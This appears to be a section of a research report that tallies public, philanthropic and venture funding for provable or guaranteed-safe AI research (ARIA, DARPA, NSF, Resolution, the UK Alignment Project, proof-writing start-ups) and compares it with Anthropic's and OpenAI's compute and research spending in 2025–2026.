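The military has made much more money available for using frontier AI than for ANSR, DARPA's main effort to assure AI. In mid-2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with ceilings of $200 million each, Forecast International reports. Together the ceilings are 42 times ANSR's budget for that year. This is not a comparison of research spending, because the companies may receive less and the contracts pay for prototypes.

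### The National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research at American universities. Its main contribution to guaranteed-safe AI was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme of about $20 million. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) set deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024 and named Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two linked philanthropic organisations, as partners. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for about a quarter of the programme's total, so adding public and philanthropic funding together could count that $5 million twice.

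NSF announced $10.9 million of awards from the first round. According to ExecutiveGov, they went to 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. One project is clearly core, since its team planned to use a formal specification to guide reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Other projects concerned "safety-aware" learning algorithms more generally, which may or may not lead to a proof. Counting the whole programme as core therefore gives an upper limit on core funding, as it does for ANSR.

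NSF now lists the programme as archived, so it is closed to new proposals. Teams may still be spending grants from the two rounds, but there is no third round to replace them when they run out.

NSF's Formal Methods in the Field programme pairs specialists in formal methods with researchers in other areas of computing, such as networks or embedded systems, to solve a practical problem together. The programme is adjacent to guaranteed-safe AI research, although a project that verified a neural network would count as core. Sorting its many awards would mean reading each project's aims.

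### A low and a high total

Fiscal 2025 is the best recent year for a comparison because ANSR was still running at full size and DARPA had not yet moved its programmes into the new budget elements. The low total below includes only core programmes, and the high total adds AIQ and formal methods for ordinary software.

| Programme | Low total, 2025 | High total, 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSR | $19.0 million | $19.0 million | Budget book |
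| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | $20 million over an assumed four years |
| V-SPELLS | – | $8.0 million | $40 million over an assumed five years |
| PROVERS | – | $21.3 million | HACMS's yearly average, as a stand-in |
| AIQ | – | $14.2 million | ANSR's average for 2023–2025, as a stand-in |
| Total | $24.0 million | $67.5 million | |

The low total is fairly reliable, because nearly four-fifths of it comes from one line in a budget book. The high total is much less certain, because more than half of it comes from PROVERS and AIQ, and both figures are guesses based on the cost of similar programmes. The high total also leaves out Formal Methods in the Field, so the true total could be higher.

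Most of the gap exists because the military urgently needs to secure its aircraft, weapons and networks, whether or not they contain AI. Formal methods for software were also mature enough by 2012 to be worth buying. V-SPELLS and PROVERS, which continue that work on software, account for about two-thirds of the difference between the totals. Proofs about AI systems have less certain benefits and fewer established methods, and DARPA has mostly funded them through one or two programmes at a time.

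A looser definition would widen the gap further, because many cybersecurity programmes include some formal methods. DARPA's budget request for 2014 included $23.1 million for HACMS and $28 million for CRASH, a programme that used the immune system as a model for secure computers. CRASH's plans included tools for building verified operating systems, as well as new hardware and automatic repair. Counting all of CRASH would have more than doubled that year's total for formal methods, though only part of the money paid for proofs.

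The high total equals only about 1.6% of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025, and the low total equals 0.6%. On the core measure, the United States government was spending only slightly more than ARIA's yearly average.

The core figure may also have fallen since. The 2026 budget request for ANSR was $15 million lower than its 2025 budget. A CLARA team can receive at most $1 million a year on average, so DARPA would have to fund 15 teams at the maximum rate to make up for that drop.

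## Philanthropic grants and venture capital for provable safety

Private donors have put far less money than ARIA or DARPA into proofs about AI systems. Their grants for clearly core work total about $1.1 million, excluding the $5 million that Open Philanthropy gave through the NSF. In July 2026, one donor announced up to $160 million for a single organisation working on alignment theory, and investors have put more than $400 million into companies whose AI writes proofs. Estimates of funding for provable safety depend mostly on whether they include those two sums.

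### Small grants for proofs about AI

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Transformer, a publication that receives Open Philanthropy funding, estimated that the funder gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Little of Open Philanthropy's money has gone to formal guarantees. One recipient is Atlas Computing, a non-profit that studies formal specifications as a way to steer future AI models. Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing* lists a $100,000 grant for exploring topics and writing proposals.

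Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given Atlas more. He makes many of his AI grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel of evaluators recommends how to divide his money. In an earlier round, he paid Atlas $795,000 before the panel finished, and the panel then recommended only $184,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round totaled $34.33 million, of which about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The grant closest to guaranteed-safe AI was $220,000 for the Topos Institute, which develops mathematical languages for describing complex systems. That is 0.6% of the round, and because the grant was for general support, counting all of it as funding for guaranteed-safe AI is a generous estimate. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists no grants for Atlas, LawZero (Yoshua Bengio's non-profit), or the Beneficial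 AI Foundation, which the physicist Max Tegmark started to promote provably safe AI.

In alignment theory, the Agent Foundations Field Network, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, the Eisenstat Research Program, Timaeus and three independent researchers were recommended for a total of about $1.9 million, almost nine times as much as Topos. All of this money is for work adjacent to provable safety. Some of it may never be paid, because part of the round consists of matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. Timaeus, for example, depends on such pledges for $206,000 of its $276,000.

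The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $10–20 million in the main track of its 2026 round, according to its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Its forecasts are a poor guide to the final sum, since it gave the same range for the whole 2025 round and then recommended well over $20 million.

Two other funders are relevant mainly for their support of work adjacent to provable safety. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds academic research. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes its AI portfolio as favoring beneficial uses and faster AI progress, with some money for safety. Renaissance Philanthropy runs the AI for Math Fund with the trading firm XTX Markets, and announced in September 2025 that the fund had awarded $18 million to 29 projects. These include tools and datasets for machine-checked mathematics, which support provable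 safety indirectly.

### What Resolution plans to prove

Resolution, the organisation with the $160 million grant, launched under the name Sequent. It has no connection with Sequent, the London software verification start-up discussed below. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, wrote in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a friend and former colleague had launched the start-up about a month earlier, and that he learned of it only after his own announcement. He changed the name within two weeks, but older articles about "Sequent" may refer to either organisation.

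Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. He founded Resolution with colleagues from its alignment team and from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need. This report counts only money that a funder has awarded, so it records the grant as $108 million. That is nine times what Transformer estimates Open Philanthropy gave to all technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

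The central theoretical aim is to prove what Resolution calls an asymptotic guarantee, a theorem that a given way of training AI will reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if training continues long enough on enough data. Formally, if *p(n)* is the probability of unsafe behaviour after *n* units of training and *δ* is the highest probability people are willing to accept, then there is some *N* such that *p(n)* ≤ *δ* for every *n* ≥ *N*.

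A developer would need to know *N* before relying on this theorem. If *N* were a billion times the training anyone could afford, the theorem would still be true but would give no assurance about any existing model. Unlike the certificate for the grid controller, which applies to one particular network, an asymptotic guarantee covers a training method and doesn't establish whether any given model it produces is safe yet.

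A second gap is that researchers have proved such theorems for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but not for neural networks or anything else powerful enough to matter here. Resolution will prove that safety follows from assumptions about the training process, rather than try to prove the theorems for neural networks. Its experimenters will then try to make real training match the assumptions as closely as they can, accepting that the assumptions may never hold exactly.

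One of the training methods Resolution plans to study is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides who wins. The idea is that a judge who couldn't find the truth alone can still recognise it when one debater exposes the other's mistakes. A theorist might prove that honest argument is the best strategy for both debaters, so that the game has a safe equilibrium, but a real training run could settle on other strategies. Resolution raises this problem itself and wants specialists in learning theory and game theory to work out which equilibria training can reach.

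Some of this work arguably counts as guaranteed-safe AI, whose definition allows for convergent estimates of harm as well as full proofs. Low-probability estimation, one of Resolution's areas of interest, could produce such an estimate of how often a particular network will fail in ways too rare to appear in testing. However, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* does not list that area in the initial portfolio, which consists of learning theory, scalable oversight (methods such as debate), complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy and the study of the "personas" that models adopt. It also notes that the aim is not necessarily a complete proof of safety. A useful result might be that one family of algorithms works and another runs into an obstacle.

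Resolution's work is adjacent to guaranteed-safe AI because none of its plans includes a world model and a specification for checking a finished system. Its founders say they expect to settle "well short" of a proof that a superintelligence is safe. They call their proofs "toy" ones that an experiment could always strengthen.

Resolution will spend some of the money on automating research, which makes the grant partly enabling. Its researchers want AI models to do mathematics and run experiments while people choose the problems and catch the errors. Much of that mathematics will be informal, so a proof checker couldn't confirm it. The grant will cover paid use of AI models and chips for small and medium-sized experiments, but Resolution has ruled out large training runs. Its launch post names Claude Code and Codex, the programming tools of Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of this grant, the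 largest for independent alignment theory, will probably go to frontier developers.

The announcement gives no end date. If the money lasts three years, the base comes to $36 million a year and the whole grant to about $53 million a year. The base would be nearly twice ARIA's yearly average, and the whole grant would exceed the sum of that average and the low total for American public programmes.

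Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks, so at least one donor can make large grants quickly. It had sought $100–150 million, and wants to raise at least ten times as much if its automated research works. A group that promised machine-checked guarantees for real AI systems might have been able to ask for a comparable sum. Core research may be short of money because donors doubt that such guarantees are achievable, or because no team of the same standing has asked. The most obvious candidate to ask was the non-profit that ARIA would have funded with its cancelled £18 million grant.

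Size also brings advantages that small grants can't provide. Resolution's founders expect frontier developers to withhold some of their best models from general release for long periods and share them only with organisations that have strong security. A single large group can spread the cost of that security over many projects, which Topos could hardly do with $220,000. Resolution's base grant includes a small budget for funding other researchers, some of which might reach core projects, but Resolution has not disclosed the amount.

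### The UK Alignment Project and LawZero

Several of Resolution's founders previously ran the Alignment Project, an international fund that AISI launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million ($35.1 million), according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with grants averaging £450,000. Its backers include governments, companies and charities, among them Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy and ARIA. Adding the project's total to those three funders' own totals would therefore count some money twice.

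The frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic have also contributed to the fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) confirms that OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the £12 million added since the launch. A strict comparison of the two sides would subtract both contributions, but only OpenAI's amount is public. Without it, the fund is £21.4 million ($27.8 million).

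Most of the research is adjacent. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the fund's priorities from the most theoretical to the most empirical, beginning with cryptography and complexity theory and continuing through economics and cognitive science to experiments on trained models. One of them, guarantees in reinforcement learning, could well produce core results. The better-known grants show how wide the range is:

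- At Stanford, Benjamin Van Roy is building a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could predict more about the result of a training run before starting it.
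- Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the economics of incentives to AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember and what it should forget.

None of the three starts from a specification that a verifier could check, although a predictable training algorithm would make probability bounds easier to obtain. Core projects probably receive a small share of the fund, but even that could exceed the core grants from private donors described above. For illustration, a tenth of the £27 million would be $3.5 million, about three times the total of those grants.

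LawZero, another grantee, is harder to classify because Bengio is also scientific director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. LawZero started in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors who included Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. It is building what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. In the project AISI is funding, one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. The system also tracks the source and reliability of its information.

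This resembles the gatekeeper in ARIA's original plan, but the two components communicate in natural language so that people can follow the reasoning. A proof checker can't read natural language, and a trained component judges arguments less reliably than a proof checker does. LawZero therefore counts as adjacent for now, but it would move into the core if Scientist AI produced verifiable bounds on the probability of harm. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million for awards, so LawZero's award from the project is worth at most £1 million ($1.3 million).

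The fund may not continue in its present form. In February 2026 AISI planned to open a second round that summer, but it has since closed applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It still expects to offer other academic grants. If some of the people and money would otherwise have gone into that second round, Resolution's net addition to alignment theory may be less than the full $108 million.

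### Nvidia's computing pledge

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, promised $250 million worth of computing for AI safety research in Britain over five years. Its stated value is larger than Resolution's grant, but none of it is cash. Researchers will get $50 million worth of computing a year in British data centres, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) also describes the commitment as capacity rather than grant payments.

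The named beneficiaries are an Oxford laboratory that studies open-ended learning, a University College London laboratory that designs open AI architectures, and Imperial College London, which will work on safety engineering and robotics. Radar Digital lists safeguards for autonomous agents, the safety of open models and threat testing among the subjects, but doesn't mention formal proof. Nvidia has not said how much each laboratory will get. Most of the capacity is for the wider British safety community, so a verification team could still apply for some.

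Until one does, the core part of the pledge is zero. Adding the rest to a total for grants would be misleading anyway, because a laboratory can't use free computing to pay the salaries of more proof specialists. Free computing would help more with the enormous searches for proofs and certificates that AI systems can run on their own, or with experiments on trained models, which is where most of the named research lies.

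### The total with and without Resolution

The table adds up the awards described above at their full value, whatever period they cover. It leaves out Nvidia's pledge and also Open Philanthropy's $5 million for the NSF, which the American public total already includes.

| Type of money | Without Resolution | With its base grant | With the whole grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core: Atlas Computing and Topos | $1.1 million | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
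| Adjacent: alignment theorists, LawZero and the Alignment Project | $67.0 million | $175.0 million | $227.0 million |
| Enabling: AI for Math Fund | $18.0 million | $18.0 million | $18.0 million |
| Total | $86.1 million | $194.1 million | $246.1 million |

Resolution's base grant more than doubles the total, and the full sum nearly triples it. Classing Resolution as core would make philanthropic funding for guaranteed-safe AI appear to have risen a hundredfold in one month, even though donors had funded no additional proofs about AI systems.

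The core line is also the most likely to be too low, because it depends on a few small grants, and one overlooked donation of a million dollars would nearly double it. The middle line overstates philanthropy because the Alignment Project's $35.1 million includes government and company money. These errors don't change the order of the lines. Donors have given much more for theory about how AI learns than for proofs about what a given system will do.

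Resolution expects the OpenAI Foundation and people who became rich through Anthropic's share offering to give far more to AI safety. These donations would rise and fall with the value of the frontier developers. Tallinn already has a financial tie to one of them, having led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

### Venture capital for AI that writes proofs

Investors have put more into machine-written proofs than donors have put into all the work in the table. The five companies below have announced rounds worth about $437 million. Companies in this market raise money often, so the totals may now be higher, particularly for those whose last listed round is from 2025.

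| Company | Announced rounds | Date of last round listed | Main use of its proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | $295 million | November 2025 | Mathematics |
| &Truth | $70 million | October 2026 | Ordinary software |
| Axiom | $64 million | September 2025 | Mathematics |
| Theorem | $6 million | January 2026 | Ordinary software |
| Sequent | $2.2 million | November 2026 | Financial software |

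Harmonic's three rounds raised $75 million in 2024, $100 million in July 2025 and $120 million four months later, when investors valued the company at $1.45 billion. Axiom raised its $64 million in a seed round, a company's first substantial investment. Together the two mathematics companies account for more than four-fifths of the money.

Few people pay for theorems, so these investors presumably expect to profit from other uses of the technology. A proof checker can grade an AI's answers automatically, without the errors that inattention causes in human grading. A company can therefore train a model on vast numbers of problems without hiring experts to grade them, and the resulting AI may also reason reliably about engineering or finance. The investors also hope to sell checked reasoning to customers who need to avoid mistakes. Harmonic and Axiom count as enabling because this plan doesn't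 require a theorem about the safety of an AI system.

&Truth focuses more directly on software. It launched publicly on 29 October 2026 with $70 million in seed funding, nearly as much as ARIA's budget for Safeguarded AI. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* describes two products in development. The first is a shared set of mathematical models of programming languages and systems, written for the proof assistant Lean. The second turns a customer's business requirements into formal specifications, and the company calls it a specification factory.

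Its founders include Clark Barrett, who directs Stanford's Center for Automated Reasoning, and Ilya Sergey, who started a verification laboratory at the National University of Singapore. They say that AI already makes proof work at least 100 times faster and that their own methods speed it up by another factor of 100. TrustList notes that these figures come from the company, which has no public product or customer yet. Investors are betting mainly on the team and on the prospect that AI will soon write more code than people can review.

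&Truth has not named its investors and describes them only as "formative AI safety and venture capital leaders". Some investors may care about safety as much as profit. Tallinn is again an example, as his investment firm, Metaplanet, co-led Sequent's $2.2 million round with Frachtis, a venture capital firm. But a company that takes such money still needs customers, and they decide which proofs it writes.

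*London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) reports that Sequent's first paying customer is the exchange Curve, which is buying a proof of a limit on how much any user can take from depositors. Sequent's chief executive, Charles Cooper, leads development of Vyper, a programming language for financial contracts on the Ethereum network. In 2021 he accidentally introduced a flaw into Vyper's compiler, and two years later attackers used it to take more than $60 million from Curve and other projects. Ramana Kumar, who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, offered to help prove the compiler correct, and he and Cooper turned that work into a company.

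Curve knows how much money a flaw can cost it, and it benefits directly from preventing the next one. A proof that an AI system won't cause a disaster is harder to sell, because most of the people it protects are not the buyer's customers. The exceptions are systems whose failure costs their owners money, such as electricity grid controllers. Investors might fund core research on these systems once grid operators want to buy AI controllers and regulators ask for proofs.

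Theorem has raised $6 million from investors and shares one of 15 small ARIA grants with Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* gives a maximum of £500,000 for each of these grants, which are separate from the agency's programmes. Together they could add as much as £7.5 million ($9.8 million) to the £59 million for Safeguarded AI, though some fund work on ordinary software. Another grant funds a project to verify AI safety at the hardware level, which few investors would fund at such an early stage.

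The $437 million is still useful to guaranteed-safe AI research because researchers can use the tools it funds. If Harmonic or &Truth builds a strong prover, a university team could use it to check the conditions on a certificate for a grid controller. The team would still have to supply the world model and the specification. &Truth's specification factory may help with the specification, but it starts from business requirements, and software companies have no commercial reason to model how grid frequency responds when a power station fails.

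Access to a venture-backed company's tools is also uncertain, because the company can raise its prices, keep its best model for its own use, or sell itself to a frontier developer. &Truth plans to publish its basic libraries as open source, so other researchers could build on them whatever happened to the company, but the prover that makes the libraries valuable might remain private.

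## What frontier developers spend on compute and staff

Anthropic's accounts are the best starting point because the company had to publish them before it could sell shares. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from documents that journalists have seen. Google and Meta publish accounts that cover the whole company, not just its AI laboratories.

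### Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025. Epoch AI had estimated $6.8 billion from press reports, about 7% too low. In the first six months of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion, more than in all of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that the cost rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter. That comes to about $9.8 billion.

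| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 71 cents |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | 58 cents |

Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter compute under short-term contracts. In its amended prospectus, the company attributed its $567 million operating loss mainly to this $5.0 billion of compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Some of the increase in compute spending since the second quarter therefore went to higher prices rather than more computing.

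Anthropic's compute spending was $433 million in 2023 and has roughly quadrupled each year since, while OpenAI's has tripled each year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend $39 billion a year.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That would cover almost four years of compute at the third-quarter rate, even if the company earned nothing. Anthropic raised additional money by going public in November.

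Anthropic's operating expenses for the third quarter, $17.5 billion, are a better guide to what it spent than its net loss of $23.3 billion. Most of that loss was an accounting charge on notes it had issued that convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did.

### Why Anthropic's commitments have so many totals

News reports in late October put Anthropic's future computing commitments at between $518 billion and about $800 billion. The October prospectus described individual contracts but left the total blank, so each writer had to decide what to add up. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives its figure in the title. The investor Tomasz Tunguz used $637 billion, which *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) quotes and also rounds up to "almost $650 billion". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the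 total at roughly $800 billion.

One contract probably explains much of the difference between the lower estimates. Anthropic could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029, at a rate due to reach $3.1 billion a month, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Without that contract, Tunguz's total falls from $637 billion to about $517 billion, very close to the lowest published figure. Including or excluding the contract is equally reasonable, because Anthropic expects to use it but can cancel it.

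On 2 November, Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. This included deals signed after the end of September, which partly explains why it was so much higher than the October estimates. Anthropic was also still adding commitments, and the one to Google's cloud alone grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings. The $900.9 billion in the later amendment is the same measure two weeks later and replaces all the earlier totals.

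Half the money is a long way off. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) breaks down the $895.4 billion by date:

- $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027;
- another $377.7 billion falls due by the end of 2030;
- the remaining $447.9 billion falls due by 2045.

The middle instalment averages $116 billion a year, about three times what Anthropic was paying for compute in the third quarter of 2026. Many of the contracts set minimum payments, which Anthropic owes even if it doesn't need the capacity. The commitments therefore help in judging whether the gap with guaranteed-safe AI research will widen.

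### OpenAI's spending

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. The figures come from audited documents that Zitron (2026) described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and that the Financial Times confirmed separately. Zitron also reports a loss of about $38.5 billion. Spending exceeded revenue by only $21 billion, so the other $17.5 billion must have come from items outside ordinary spending, which makes the loss the wrong number to use here.

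The company spent $8.6 billion on research and development in the first quarter of 2026, slightly more than it spent on everything in an average quarter of 2025. At that rate, it would spend $34.4 billion a year. This measure is broader than research compute because research and development expense normally also includes researchers' pay.

For later quarters, outsiders can work out total costs but not the research share. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion for the same period. Adding the two gives total costs of about $20.9 billion, up from $16.8 billion in the second quarter.

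Those adjusted figures leave out pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. With that pay included, OpenAI's costs were about $23.5 billion, more than two-thirds of what it spent in all of 2025.

If research spending rose after the first quarter, as total costs did between the second and third quarters, $34.4 billion is too low. A 25% increase would bring it to $43 billion. The ratios below use $34.4 billion because it comes from a reported research figure.

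### Staff costs and headcount

Anthropic's stock pay in the third quarter was an estimated $1.1 billion, based on its profit margins. Nolan reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, or a profit of about $2.5 billion, which excludes stock pay and the charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. The actual result was an operating loss of $567 million, so the two excluded items total about $3.1 billion. The donation programme accounts for $2.0 billion of that, leaving about $1.1 billion of stock pay. The same method gives at most $1.2 billion for the second quarter.

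Salaries are harder to isolate. Excluding compute and the donation charge, Anthropic's third-quarter expenses were $5.7 billion, which covered stock pay, salaries, marketing, fees to cloud companies and all other costs. Staff cost between $1.1 billion and $5.7 billion, so compute cost at least 1.7 times as much as staff.

OpenAI's stock pay is more than twice Anthropic's. At $2.6 billion a quarter, it averages $28 million a day, more than ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme spends in an average year. Stock pay uses no cash, and existing shareholders bear the cost because their holdings are diluted. But it still pays for researchers' time, so leaving it out of the comparison would understate what the companies put into their work.

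Both companies employ few people for budgets of this size. Fried puts Anthropic's revenue per employee at $6.6 million at the end of the third quarter, using data that divide twelve months' revenue by the latest annual headcount. Anthropic's revenue for the year to September was about $35–38 billion, depending on revenue in the last quarter of 2025, which would mean 5,200 to 5,800 employees. However, the October prospectus had full accounts only to June, and if the data provider used the year to June, the headcount would be about 2,900 to 3,400.

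Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* supports the smaller headcount, at least for the spring. In May 2026 it put revenue per employee at roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI. At each company's second-quarter revenue rate, that implies about 3,300 employees at Anthropic and 4,100 at OpenAI. Anthropic may have hired quickly since then, so these figures support only a range of 3,000 to 6,000.

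### Google, Meta and the cost of data centres

Google and Meta spend more on data centres than Anthropic or OpenAI spends on compute, but their capital spending is a poor measure of model development. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the combined capital spending of Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. At that rate, a full year's spending would be $624 billion.

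Most of that money doesn't go to training Google's or Meta's models. Google uses its data centres for search, video and email, and rents capacity to other companies, with Anthropic among the biggest tenants. If Google builds a data centre and Anthropic rents it, adding Google's capital spending to Anthropic's compute bill counts the same machines twice. Meta needs AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements its users see, as well as for its AI laboratory.

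The timing of reported spending also depends on whether a company builds or rents its data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the building and equipment lasted five years, the average cost would be $8.5 billion a year. A company that builds the centre reports the $38 billion as capital spending at the start, while a company that rents it reports a smaller sum every year. Comparing the two in a year of heavy construction would make the builder look more than four times as committed to AI, even if both used identical computers.

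Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity each laboratory uses, with separate figures for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. These figures combine research, training and service to customers, and they measure chips instead of dollars. They allow a comparison between Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, but they can't serve as the numerator of a spending ratio. The ratios here therefore include only Anthropic and OpenAI, and they understate frontier development as a whole.

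### Research compute and serving customers

Anthropic's IPO prospectus has the newest breakdown of its compute spending. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If the rest all went to research and development, that share was at least $6.0 billion, or $11.9 billion at an annual rate. This excludes researchers' pay, so Anthropic's full research and development expense was higher.

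Anthropic's research share has not fallen as its sales have grown. Epoch AI estimated it at 60% for 2025, and a cautious reading of the new figure is two-thirds.

The same share of the third-quarter bill would be $6.6 billion, or $26.2 billion a year. This estimate is less certain, because Anthropic may have bought much of its short-term compute to meet demand from customers. If research took only half the compute, the yearly figure would be $19.7 billion.

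It has also become harder to distinguish research from serving customers by how chips are used. Training a model used to be research, and running a finished one meant a customer was paying for answers. Developers now also run models on a large scale for themselves, to write code, test new versions, and generate the attempts from which a model learns by trial and error. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, class this as "internal inference", separate from customers' use. An estimate that treats all inference as a cost of sales would understate research spending.

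### The ratios step by step

OpenAI spends $34.4 billion a year on research and development, about 1,800 times the average of $19.2 million a year for ARIA's programme over four years. Averaging over three and a half years instead gives $21.9 million a year and a ratio of about 1,570.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $61.5 million a day in the second quarter. ARIA's whole budget of £59 million would have paid for 30 hours at that rate, and for 17 hours at the third-quarter rate.

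ARIA is only one funder, however, and the broader comparison needs yearly totals for the whole field. Many of the grants and investments have no published end date. Spreading those over three years, as an assumption, gives the following sums:

| Money | What it includes | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Core | ARIA, $19.2 million; American public programmes, $24.0 million; private grants, $1.1 million | $44.3 million |
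| Adjacent | Other American programmes, $43.5 million; Resolution's base grant, $36.0 million; other alignment theory, $22.3 million | $101.8 million |
| Enabling | Companies whose AI writes proofs, $145.7 million; AI for Math Fund, $6.0 million | $151.7 million |
| Total | | $297.8 million |

The core line is a high estimate because it counts all of ARIA's budget and treats small private grants as if they recurred every year. The US figures are for fiscal 2025.

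Dividing the companies' research spending by these totals gives the ratios below. The OpenAI column includes researchers' pay and the Anthropic columns don't.

| Compared with | OpenAI research and development, early 2026 ($34.4 billion a year) | Anthropic research compute, first half of 2026 ($11.9 billion a year) | Anthropic research compute, third quarter of 2026 ($26.2 billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
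| ARIA alone | 1,790 | 620 | 1,370 |
| All core money | 780 | 270 | 590 |
| Core and adjacent | 240 | 82 | 180 |
| Core, adjacent and enabling | 116 | 40 | 88 |

Each company spends several hundred times as much on research as the entire field spends directly on proofs about AI systems. Together they spend about $60.6 billion a year on research, based on OpenAI's early-2026 rate and Anthropic's third-quarter rate. That is 1,370 times the core total, and still about 200 times the field's total when all adjacent and enabling funding is included.

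The ratios in the bottom row depend on how quickly companies spend their money, because nearly half of the row's funding is venture capital. A company that raises $100 million may spend it in eighteen months or keep much of it in the bank. OpenAI's ratio in that row would be 93 if the five proof companies spent their money in two years, and 144 if they took five.

### What moves the ratio most

Two choices each change the result by a factor of six or more. One is how broadly to define the field. Counting the full total instead of core money alone lowers OpenAI's ratio from 780 to 116, mostly because of Resolution and the proof companies.

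The ratio also depends on the date. Anthropic's research compute cost about $4.4 billion in 2025, if Epoch AI's 60% share applies to the cost in the filing. At the third-quarter rate, it cost six times as much. Against the same core total, the ratio rises from about 100 to 590 in a year. Two accurate articles can therefore give ratios this far apart if one uses 2025 accounts and the other uses the latest quarter.

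Safety funding is growing too slowly to offset this. If ARIA's spending rose to $28.6 million a year in 2027, the core total would grow by only a fifth. If Anthropic's compute quadrupled again over the same period, as it has in recent years, and the share used for research stayed the same, the ratio of its research compute spending to the core total would still more than triple.

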